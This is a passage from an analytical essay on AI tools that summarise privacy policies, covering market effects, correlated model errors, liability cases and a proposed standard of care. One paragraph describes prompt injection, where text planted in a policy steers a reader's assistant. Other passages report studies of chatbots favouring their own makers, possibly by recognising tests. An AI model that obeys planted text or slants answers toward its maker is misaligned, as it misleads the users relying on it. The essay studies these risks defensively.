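No published study seems to have measured which of these effects is larger for privacy policies. Sun and colleagues recruited through social platforms and personal networks. Of their participants, 80% had a degree, 20% had only a high school diploma, and 45% called themselves digital beginners, but the paper doesn't report separate results for the last two groups. PRISMe's 22 users included nine researchers, four university students and a data protection officer. A trial could compare the gains by education and first language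 if it recruited more widely and had several hundred people in each group.

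## How companies, markets and courts respond to automated readers

If enough customers used automated readers and left companies that had bad terms, those companies would have to improve their terms for everybody, including people who never use one. But companies could write their policies to suit these tools, and courts could lose sympathy for people who didn't check. Most of this is still prediction, though there is good evidence on how rarely people read terms, and some on whether chatbots favour the companies that made them.

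### The informed minority

Lawyers call the failure to read terms the no-reading problem. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2014) describes two harms that people attribute to it: customers can't really consent to terms they don't know, and companies have no reason to compete on them. *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms* (Boyack) adds that little stops terms from growing longer and harsher when nobody reads them.

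One well-known argument is that a few careful customers protect the rest. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, call this the informed-minority hypothesis and note that people often use it to argue against regulation. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, makes $10 profit on each, and could make another 50 cents per customer by selling their data, but some customers would find out and leave.

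| Customers who leave | Profit lost | Earned by selling the others' data | Effect on the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 | $499 | Gains $479 |
| 40 | $400 | $480 | Gains $80 |
| 50 | $500 | $475 | Loses $25 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $450 | Loses $550 |

If about 5% of customers would leave a shop that sold their data, the shop does better by not selling anyone's data, which also protects the other 95% even if they never read the privacy policy.

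Bakos and colleagues tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. In NYU Law's interview *Focusing on the Fine Print*, Marotta-Wurgler says the informed-minority argument doesn't appear to hold in this market.

In the same study, Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is reading and understanding a licence agreement, since opening one takes a single click. A language model can do that work, which is a reason for optimism about automated readers.

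### Where the chain breaks

A customer will leave a shop over a term that lets it sell their data only if they use a tool to read the policy, the tool reports the term, they care about it, and there is a better shop. Suppose that 20% of customers use a tool, the tool catches the term 80% of the time, half of those warned care enough to leave, and half of those have an acceptable alternative. Suppose also that selling data stops being profitable if 5% of customers leave. Then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4% leave, and the shop keeps selling data. If the tool never missed the term, 5% would leave and selling data would be unprofitable. But if only one customer in ten had an alternative, even a perfect tool would drive away just 1%.

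Customers have the fewest alternatives where companies collect the most data. Green points out in Kiplinger that it is hard to use the internet without running into something owned by Google or Meta. Rivals may also have nearly the same terms. The law professor Hoffman suggests in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant* that companies often copy terms from elsewhere without much thought. That leaves customers less choice, although a company that never thought about a term may give it up easily.

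Privacy usually has no visible price. Customers who would pay a dollar more to keep their data private rarely get the option. On a free service funded by advertising, the people most likely to leave over tracking are often those who already block it, so the company loses little revenue when they leave.

The argument also depends on everyone getting the same terms. If the shop could recognise the 20% who use automated readers and quietly exempt them from data sales, it could sell everyone else's data without losing customers. Similarly, Arbel and Shapira (2020) argue that sellers behave well mainly because of a few very persistent complainers, whom they call "nudniks", and that sellers increasingly use data to identify and neutralise them.

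### Arbel and Becher's smart readers

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel Becher made the case for automated readers before ChatGPT existed, in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022). Using examples from language models of the time, they described four things that a "smart reader" could do with a contract or privacy policy:

1. **Simplify it.** The tool turns legal language into plain language.
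2. **Personalise it.** The tool explains the same clause differently to a teenager and to an experienced buyer, or adapts it to the reader's language and culture.
3. **Interpret it.** The tool answers questions about what a term means and gives examples of its effects.
4. **Compare and judge it.** The tool scores the document, shows the industry average and names competitors with better terms.

*Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, the researchers' own short account in The Regulatory Review, includes a clause from a tablet computer's licence. The clause applies Californian law, except to "a consumer based in the United Kingdom", who gets the law of the place where they live. The model's explanation was clear and short, but it extended the exception to anyone living in the UK, so a British company buying tablets for its staff would have got the wrong answer. When asked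 what "severability" meant, the model correctly explained that the rest of the licence survives if a court strikes out one part.

Comparison matters most for the informed minority, because a customer who knows only one shop's terms has no reason to prefer another. According to Stacy-Ann Elvy's review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Arbel and Becher expect smart readers to encourage "term competition" in some markets even without wide adoption. Collecting the terms is no longer the hard part. *LLM-Based Analysis of 1.8M Shopping Terms* (2025) describes a system that gathered terms from thousands of shopping websites and used language models to find the ones that could cost customers money. It is still unclear whether shoppers would change shops because of such a comparison. Privacy scores also compare only companies' written policies, which many companies don't follow.

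### Their warnings, and some replies

Arbel and Becher warned that companies could exploit a model's blind spots through adversarial attacks, small changes to a text that mislead a model while looking harmless to a person. They thought the legal system was poorly equipped to detect or deter this. But privacy policies are public, so anyone can run several models on one, compare the answers with a lawyer's reading, and repeat the test when the wording changes. A company would also have to mislead all the popular models, and do it again whenever one was updated. That makes a lasting attack difficult, but a brief one could still affect many customers.

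Their second concern was bias. A tool that adapts its explanations to the reader might explain rights in less detail to people it takes to be less educated. Developers can test for this by posing as different users and asking the same question. The tool should also be compared with the help people get now, which for most is none. It is harder for outsiders to test whether the companies themselves discriminate, for example by giving worse terms to customers who don't use a tool. A machine-written summary of the article on Arbel's website mentions laws against unfair and deceptive practices as a possible remedy.

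The same summary raises the risk of "overcompliance", in which people obey an unenforceable term because the tool reported it as binding. If a shop's terms say that customers give up their rights under the CCPA, a faithful summary would repeat this, and a Californian might believe it even though the waiver is void. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines penalising companies that include many unenforceable terms. In the meantime, a tool that checked terms against the law could flag some of them.

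Arbel and Becher's last warning was that judges and lawmakers might weaken consumer protections too early. Many of these protections are justified by the fact that people don't read the terms. Elvy reports their view that smart readers may soon make that justification obsolete but leave others in place, such as other market failures. If the tools work well enough, some protections would be unnecessary, and keeping them has drawbacks. But the shop example suggests that even a customer with perfect knowledge can have no alternative. Arbel and Becher did not want to abandon the existing safeguards, and they later found enough errors when they tested summaries to support that caution.

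### Writing for a machine

Reassuring language in privacy policies already reaches users through language models, as Freiberger and colleagues found with TikTok's "trusted partners", though TikTok presumably wrote that phrase for people. A company could run several drafts of its policy through the popular chatbots and publish the one that got the most favorable summary, much as companies adjust web pages to rank higher in search results. Every sentence in the published policy could still be true. There is no good evidence yet that companies do this with privacy policies, but it would be cheap and hard to detect.

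In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, Hoffman predicts that consumer contracts will become vaguer about when a company can refuse a claim, and stricter about procedure. A language model is good at finding arguments against a clear rule, but less useful against a phrase like "in the landlord's reasonable judgment", because the dispute depends on facts that the customer may not have. Deadlines and required documents let companies reject a claim without discussing its merits.

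A privacy policy that followed this pattern might promise to delete data "where reasonably practicable", and only for people who submit the right form and evidence. An automated reader could help a customer a lot with the form, but the customer still wouldn't know what the company considers practicable.

Hoffman also takes seriously the opposite possibility, that contracts might become more detailed because companies can use AI to look for gaps in their own drafts. He observes that, so far, people mostly use AI after signing, when something has gone wrong. One New York tenant used ChatGPT to write to her landlord about a rent increase that followed her complaints about broken laundry machines, and the machines got fixed. If customers mostly use AI this way, companies may feel more pressure from well-written complaints than from people who compare policies before they buy.

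A company could also include text in its policy aimed at the language model. The model receives the policy and the user's question together, and it may follow a sentence in the policy as an instruction when it should only report it. In principle, a site could use this to influence the summary with text that human visitors never notice. Text that exists only to steer a customer's assistant would be very hard to defend as honest disclosure, whereas a phrase like "trusted partner" might have an innocent explanation. Tools are less exposed if they work from the text a visitor can see and quote the passage behind each claim.

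Oxford Law Blogs (2026) discusses "agentic disclosures", a more honest way to write for machines. Companies would address these disclosures to AI agents so that each agent could pick out what matters to its user. Like the proposal for longer policies, this would let companies publish more detail without burdening anyone. It would also make people more dependent on the agent, since few would look at the original.

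### One mistake, many users

When people read a policy on their own, their mistakes differ. Some think an opt-out covers more than it does, others think it covers less, and a few get it right. If they all ask the same model and it misses a clause, none of them learns about it, so there is no informed minority for that clause. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the general theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person who uses it and still leave everyone worse off than varied, less accurate judgements would.

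The risk of a chatbot giving everyone the same wrong answer can be overstated, because it doesn't always give the same answer. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, collected 1,536 responses to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries, and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. A shared mistake also has one advantage over scattered ones, because a developer who learns of it can correct it for everybody.

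Asking a second chatbot is a limited check on the first, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

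*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two strangers taking the same exam would share some mistakes. Whatever the cause, a user who consults a second model won't discover a mistake that both models make.

Suppose two chatbots answer a yes-or-no question about privacy policies, and each is wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong 1% of the time, and an answer they agreed on would be right about 99% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. If the two chatbots' errors had a correlation of 0.75, both would be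 wrong 7.75% of the time (0.1² + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.9). The second chatbot would then expose fewer than a quarter of the first one's mistakes, and an answer they agreed on would be right about 92% of the time.

The real figure for privacy policies is probably better than that, because the answer to a question about a policy is often in the text. Forecasting questions are about the future, and all forecasters miss surprising events.

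### Asking a chatbot about its own maker

Someone who asks ChatGPT about OpenAI's privacy policy, or Gemini about Google's, is relying on the company's own product. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer has a conflict of interest when it has a commercial stake in how users behave and also controls the features that shape the assistant's replies. The paper focuses mainly on the incentive to keep users engaged, but the same reasoning applies to a company that wants people to accept its data practices. According to *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026), developers' consumer terms generally don't accept a fiduciary role, meaning a legal duty of loyalty like the one a lawyer owes a client.

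Green asked chatbots to summarise their own makers' policies and found that Gemini's summary of Google's policy left out a lot. All the summaries she got were short, so the omissions aren't evidence of bias.

Better tests exist for other subjects. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They published their analysis plan in advance. Other models scored how favourable the answers were. On the resulting measure of partiality, 0 is neutral and 1 means total praise for the model's own maker and total condemnation of the other companies. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no clear partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

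At the four companies whose models were biased, the newest model was the least biased. The newer models may have really improved, or they may have been better at recognising a test. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been replaced.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that is closer to summarising a policy, because the bias lay in what the model included. A user was considering a better-paid but duller job at another company and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the new job was at Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more rewarding, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The model mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers in the first case and 6% in the second. OpenAI's models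 showed no such bias, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

An answer like that can be accurate in every line, and so can a summary that covers a company's security measures but leaves out its advertising partners.

The bias seems to depend partly on names. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT slightly higher than one who praised Gemini, but the preference reversed when the researchers told it that it was Gemini. Betley and colleagues had AI agents choose the best of several answers, all from one model but labelled with different models' names. The agents tended to favour names from their own company, and the bias vanished when they were told to load only the questions and answers. A user could try replacing the company's name with "the company" before pasting in its policy. This would work less well for a famous company,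 because a model would recognise its products anyway.

None of these experiments used privacy policies, so it remains unknown whether chatbots treat their makers' data practices leniently. *DarkBench* (2025), a set of test prompts for manipulative behaviour, checks separately for favouritism towards a model's own brand and for summaries that shift the meaning of a text. A researcher could easily combine the two checks by giving a chatbot the same policy under its maker's name and under a rival's, then counting the conditions omitted from each summary.

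### The duty to read

American courts have long held people to the written terms of a contract whether or not they read them. Benoliel and Becher (2019), in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, explain that courts routinely apply this "duty to read" to consumers. Companies have no matching duty to write readable terms. The results can be severe, as in the case of Celsius, where a judge relied on the terms of use in ruling that the company owned its users' deposits (*LLM-Based Analysis of 1.8M Shopping Terms*).

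Benoliel and Becher applied readability formulas to the sign-up contracts of 500 popular websites and found them about as hard to read as academic articles. According to Jotwell's review of their article, they suggest that judges relax the duty to read when a contract is unreadable. But Hoffman describes later work in which Arbel found that readability formulas don't agree well with each other, and that consumer contracts are on average about as readable as magazine articles. The length of these contracts is a better excuse for not reading them than their difficulty, but it is also the excuse that automated readers weaken most.

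A court could reason that anyone with a phone can have a contract explained in a minute, so ignorance of its terms is the customer's own choice. Hoffman predicts that legal standards will begin to assume AI help and penalise people who don't use it, who will tend to be already disadvantaged. He cites no court decision that has done this.

*Read But Not Understood?*, an article on home insurance, distinguishes people who don't read the terms from people who read them but don't understand them. The first group may have made a sensible choice about their time, but the second did what the law asks. Someone who consults a chatbot and gets a wrong answer belongs in the second group. Holding them to the actual terms would punish them for an error they had no practical way to notice.

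A stronger duty to read could also make companies less open. *Duty to Read vs Duty to Disclose Fine Print* (D'Agostino, De Benedetto and Sobbrio, 2023) uses an economic model to compare a duty on customers to read with a duty on sellers to disclose. When customers bear the duty to read, sellers point out a clause only if doing so takes less effort than reading it. The model implies that if automated readers make reading almost effortless, sellers will have even less reason to point out unfavorable clauses.

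The duty to read is more limited for privacy policies than elsewhere. A privacy policy is often a notice rather than a contract, and Californians keep their right to have their data deleted whatever the terms say. The duty could matter more when a company argues that a customer consented to tracking, or that its practices misled nobody because the policy described them. Both arguments are easier to make if the court assumes that the customer had a language model to read the policy.

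## What tool makers, platforms and regulators owe users

If courts start expecting customers to have a language model read the terms, someone has to be responsible for the model's mistakes. As of December 2026, the law deals fairly well with makers that exaggerate their tools' accuracy and with companies whose own chatbots misinform customers. It gives much less protection to a person who asks a general chatbot about another company's policy, gets a false assurance and hands over their data.

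### What makers may claim

The closest American case involves DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and never hired lawyers to check its advice. In letters to people who commented on the case, the FTC mentioned an advertisement claiming that the service could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the owner's email address. The final order, which the commissioners approved 5–0 in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and tell its subscribers from 2021 to 2023 about the settlement. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

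A second case is even more relevant to automated readers because it concerned an accuracy figure. Workado advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The National Law Review reports that in independent testing the program was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Workado must now have and keep "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about how well the program works.

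A maker that advertised its policy reader as "97% accurate" because GPT-4 once sorted ready-made OPP-115 segments that well would mislead customers. They would take the figure to cover answers about their rights, which the test didn't measure.

The FTC has since become more reluctant to act against AI companies. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, saying that the complaint was legally inadequate and the order burdened innovation. Inside Privacy notes that a White House plan had required the agency to review all its final orders. But the Rytr case concerned what other people might do with a tool, whereas the DoNotPay and Workado cases concerned the companies' own advertising. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that in September 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that existing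 consumer law covers AI agents and that it is too early for new laws.

These cases offer little recourse to a customer who gets one wrong answer from a tool whose maker advertises no accuracy figure. European law doesn't fill that gap either. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Someone who opens a chatbot to ask about a privacy policy already knows that. The Act sets accuracy requirements only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a consumer tool for reading privacy policies is not among them.

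The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that they didn't use for work. Its recitals exclude purely financial losses and breaches of privacy as such, which are the usual results of a false assurance about data. A proposed directive on AI liability might have helped users misled by such assurances to prove their claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

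### What a disclaimer is worth

Most chatbots carry a warning that they can make mistakes. Courts in Germany and China have given such warnings very different weight.

In May 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop publishing false statements about a publishing house and its subsidiary in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the summaries had linked the companies to subscription scams by mixing them up with other businesses. Google argued that users could follow the links and check. The court replied that users had no reason to check, because each summary was a complete statement in itself and nothing in it suggested that it was unreliable. Google's usual warning appears in small grey type at the end, but it is unclear whether it was there at the time. Connor reports that the court also rejected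 Google's argument that people know not to trust AI blindly. The ruling is provisional, and Google said it would appeal.

The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result last winter. A chatbot had given a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted that it was right and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it wasn't. Liang explains that the court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to show that the provider was at fault. The chatbot's promise wasn't binding. According to Song and Wang, the provider had taken reasonable care by using common industry methods to improve accuracy and by reminding users that answers might be wrong.

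The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the German companies sought an injunction, which generally doesn't require fault under German law, while the Chinese user sought damages. A disclaimer can therefore help a maker that must show it took reasonable care, but it may not prevent an injunction. In the United States, the FTC's long-standing guidance is that a disclaimer can qualify a claim but can't correct a false one.

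The plaintiffs in the Munich case were companies that the summary had described too harshly, not users it had misled. Similarly, if a policy reader wrongly reports that a shop sells customers' data, the shop has a reason to sue and the money to do it. The opposite error gives the shop nothing to complain about, and its customers will probably never find out. TCI Law points out that a provider could largely protect itself by programming the AI to say nothing negative about anyone, which would make it useless to people with a problem. A policy reader programmed this way would give users false assurances.

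A general warning does little for users, wherever they live, because the same sentence appears under right and wrong answers and so can't help anyone tell them apart.

### Companies whose policies are read

The GDPR and the CCPA require disclosures, and California also requires a company to update its policy at least once a year and show the date of the last update. Neither law requires a company to let automated readers open the page or to publish the policy in a format suited to them.

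The proposals for a standard rules file and for complete, longer policies would help, but two smaller duties would help sooner. A company should exempt its privacy policy from any system that blocks AI tools, and it should give programs and people the same text. Neither requires new drafting, and a company that wants its policy read has no good reason to refuse.

The law is clearer on the chatbots that many companies run on their own sites, mainly because of the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but got no refund.

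The tribunal, in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. The customer lost something as a result.

Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

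The decision has limits as a precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't provide a copy, so the tribunal never decided whether well-drafted terms could have protected it. Moffatt could also prove the loss with two receipts, whereas someone who gives a clinic's website their medical history because its chatbot promised deletion on request may have no financial loss to show.

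A German judgment of May 2026 avoids that difficulty, because the claimant didn't need to have lost anything. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the beauty-treatment company Aesthetify after its chatbot described the two doctors who run it as specialists in plastic surgery. They had no specialist qualification. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop such claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

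Aesthetify said in its defence that the chatbot had learned only from the company's own web pages and FAQs, which contained no false statements about the two doctors. If so, the chatbot gave false answers even though its source text was correct. The company also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. The court was not persuaded, because Aesthetify had been able to stop the false answers quickly once it received a complaint. Härting, a German law firm, summarises the test as whether the company is responsible for the tool and has enough influence over it.

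DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's site. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* adds rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg that point the same way. The Hamm judgment was not final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may still rule differently. Even so, a company that puts a chatbot on its privacy page would be unwise to rely on its written policy for protection when the chatbot contradicts it.

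### Platforms and the record of app-store labels

A browser or app store could offer an automated reader to millions of people who would never look for one. App stores already do something similar with privacy labels. Apple has required a label for each app since December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. The stores set the rules for these labels, and developers supply the information.

In January 2021 Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post spot-checked about two dozen of Apple's privacy labels and found more than a dozen that were misleading or wrong. A note on Apple's site said that Apple had not verified the information. In *See No Evil* (2023), the Mozilla Foundation compared Google's labels for 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. Google objected that a policy often covers all of a company's products while a label covers one app. This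 probably explains some of the discrepancies, but Mozilla also found that Google's narrow definition of "sharing" let developers leave out transfers to service providers.

Privacy labels written by a model would go wrong in different ways from labels written by developers, who have an interest in the result. But users would still assume that the store had approved the labels it displays. A platform that shows a privacy rating beside an "install" button should therefore meet at least the standard expected of an independent tool maker, and it shouldn't be able to blame its model or the developer for errors.

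A platform such as a browser can also see which cookies a site sets, so it could check the policy against the site's behaviour, as Dawoud and colleagues did, while the user is there. Independent tools often can't do this. A warning that a site had set, say, 14 advertising cookies despite what its policy promised would be far more useful than a summary. But Google, which makes the leading browser and earns most of its money from advertising, might not build that feature.

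### Regulators

People in the EU can already ask a regulator the questions they now ask chatbots. Article 57 of the GDPR requires each data-protection authority to tell people, on request, how to exercise their rights. Few authorities could handle as many questions as a chatbot does, but they could supply reliable material for chatbots to use. An official list of who has which right, with exceptions, deadlines and the date of each change, would remove one source of error. California's consumer guide comes close, but somebody has to turn it into structured data and keep it current.

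Regulators could also publish a common test. Suppose two lawyers each read 900 policies for statements about access, deletion and opting out, at 20 minutes a policy. This would take 600 hours and cost $90,000 at $150 an hour, less than a quarter of California's fine against Ford. The regulator would have to keep some of the policies secret and replace them regularly so that tool makers couldn't train their models on the answers. No regulator appears to have done this for privacy policies.

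### A standard of care

Most of what follows is a proposal for what a maker should do before offering a tool for reading privacy policies. The proposal is not yet law, but courts could use it to judge whether the maker took reasonable care.

A tool's maker should publish how often the tool's "yes" and "no" answers are wrong for each right (access, deletion and opting out), along with the model, the date and the number of policies tested. An average across the three could hide a weak result for one of them. A maker with only 20 examples shouldn't publish a percentage. The maker also has to repeat the test when it changes the model, since the old figures apply to a different product.

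A tool should quote the sentence in the policy that supports each claim it makes. A simple program can check that the quotation appears in the text, with very little computation. This would catch invented clauses but not misreadings of real ones. When the tool answers "no" to a question about the policy, it should show the closest passage it found and how much of the policy it searched.

**Date and region.** The answer should state when the company last updated the policy, when the tool fetched it and whose rights it describes. An answer can go out of date when the law changes, and California's right to deletion will change soon. If the tool doesn't know where the user lives, it should ask, because one extra question does less harm than giving users in Ohio a wrong answer.

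The maker should set the threshold for declining to answer according to the harm a wrong answer would do. The tool should also make clear whether the policy doesn't cover the question or the page didn't load. In the first case, the user can look up the law or write to the company. In the second, they only have to paste in the text.

Aesthetify and Air Canada both learned of their chatbots' errors from outsiders. Users should be able to report an answer in a click or two, and the maker should correct the cause and tell the people who received the same answer. Such notices are feasible, since the DoNotPay and Workado orders made those companies contact their customers. The maker should also test its corrections. Aesthetify instructed its chatbot to reply neutrally to questions containing the German word for a specialist, and filtered that word out of its answers. This stopped the false claims,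 but it would have made it harder for patients to learn about the real specialists on the company's staff.

Tracing an error requires records, and Ferguson has stressed their value in cases about AI agents. But a log of privacy questions can be sensitive, for example when someone asks what an HIV clinic does with test results. The tool maker should keep the policy text, the answer and the model version, and discard the user's identity unless the user asks for a follow-up.

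**Conflicts of interest.** A tool should disclose when a policy belongs to its maker or to one of the maker's investors, major customers or advertisers. It could also offer to open the policy in a rival's tool. Disclosure takes only a sentence, so it is worth including even though experiments on how chatbots treat their makers have had mixed results.

The FTC has issued a much broader draft policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, which would treat some undisclosed steering of a model's answers as deception. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) criticised it in July. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urged the agency to withdraw it, arguing that the government can't make itself the arbiter of truth. A duty to disclose business ties avoids most of that objection because nobody has to decide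 which answer is correct.

An answer that met this standard might read as follows:

> Yes, you can probably have the shop delete your information. You told us that you live in California. The shop's policy, updated on 2 June 2026 and fetched today, reads: "California residents may ask us to delete information we collected from them." The shop can keep some records, such as those it needs for tax. You can send your request through the web form linked in the policy. We have no business ties to this shop. In our last test, 2% of "yes" answers about deletion were wrong.

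It is about 70 words long, which is more than most people want from a chatbot, but a tool could show the first two words and let the user open the rest.

### Would this kill the tools?

One objection is that almost nobody reads privacy policies, so a flawed tool is still better than none. If the law makes these tools expensive or risky to offer, companies will withdraw them or have them answer every question with "consult a lawyer", and people will go back to clicking "accept" without reading the policy.

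Makers should not have to pay for every wrong answer, and this objection is right against a rule that would require it. Suppose a free tool answers a million questions a year and 1% of its answers are false assurances. If each of those 10,000 users could collect what Moffatt did, the maker would owe over C$8 million a year. No volunteer project could survive that, and a large company would probably drop the feature.

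A duty to take care is much less of a burden. Quoting the source, showing the date and disclosing a conflict are design changes that a small team could make in a few days. Testing is expensive, but a regulator's test set would spread the cost among makers. If an individual answer turned out to be wrong, a maker that had done these things and published honest results should have a good defence, while one that had skipped them would have to explain why.

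The full standard should apply only to tools built or marketed for reading policies. A general chatbot answers questions on many subjects, and its maker can't publish separate error rates for each. But the chatbot can still quote its source, report that a page didn't load and disclose when it is discussing its own maker's policy.

The objection's premise is also weaker than it sounds. As the example of the 1,000 policies showed, a tool can leave some people worse off than having no tool. The duties matter most for these people, who don't show up in a comparison of average users.

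### Measures that need no reader

Some protections work whether or not anybody understands the policy. Birrell and colleagues distinguish between rights that people must exercise themselves and rules that bind companies regardless, such as limits on how much data they collect. They warn against generalising from research that mostly covers two laws, the GDPR and the CCPA, but conclude from 270 papers that there is a strong case for moving beyond "privacy self-management", in which each person has to protect their own data.

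| Measure | What the user does | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser opt-out signal | Switches on one setting | Sale of data and its use for targeted advertising | Sites that ignore it |
| California's deletion platform | Fills in one form | Registered data brokers | Shops, apps and other companies the user deals with directly |
| Legal limits on data use | Nothing | Whatever the law forbids | Enforcement, and practices that some people want |

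Global Privacy Control is the best-known opt-out signal. About a dozen US states require companies to honour such signals, and California's 2022 settlement with Sephora was partly about the company's failure to do so. Only some browsers offer the setting now, but a Californian law will require all of them to offer it from 1 January 2027. The European Commission proposed machine-readable privacy choices for the EU in November 2025. A signal saves the user from finding and understanding the opt-out clause on every site. It doesn't delete the user's data or provide a copy of it, and the poor compliance that Dawoud and colleagues measured won't improve just because more browsers send the signal.

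California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which covers data brokers, opened to residents in January 2026. Since August, brokers have had to check it at least once every 45 days, delete the data of everyone listed and report the outcome of each request. A broker that fails to delete someone's data faces a fine of $200 per request per day, so ignoring 1,000 requests for a month could cost it $6 million. Users fill in one form instead of spending the 25 hours on separate requests that van Kempen and colleagues recorded.

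Demand clearly exists, since the brokers' own figures for 2024, as totalled by Van Kempen and colleagues, show 58 million deletion requests and 99 million opt-outs, but only 4 million access requests. Paid services will send such requests for people in other states, but none of the ten services tested in a study the researchers cite was fully effective. DROP also has drawbacks. Users must provide their name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number, and a broker may not see a request for 45 days. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of how well brokers have complied since August.

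Outright limits on what companies can do with data go furthest in protecting users. Maryland's privacy law bans the sale of sensitive data, such as health information, and lets companies collect only what they reasonably need to provide what the customer asked for. The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using profiling to target advertisements at children. A parent doesn't have to find a clause, judge a chatbot's summary of it or fill in a form to benefit from that ban. Regulators still have to catch the companies that break it, which is difficult when data is transferred out of public view.

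A ban also takes the decision away from people who would have agreed. The loss is small when nearly everyone would refuse, as with the sale of medical records to advertisers, and the ban saves millions of people from having to ask the same question. The loss is larger for something like personalised recommendations, which some people value and others dislike. An automated reader is most useful for choices like this, where the right answer depends on the person.
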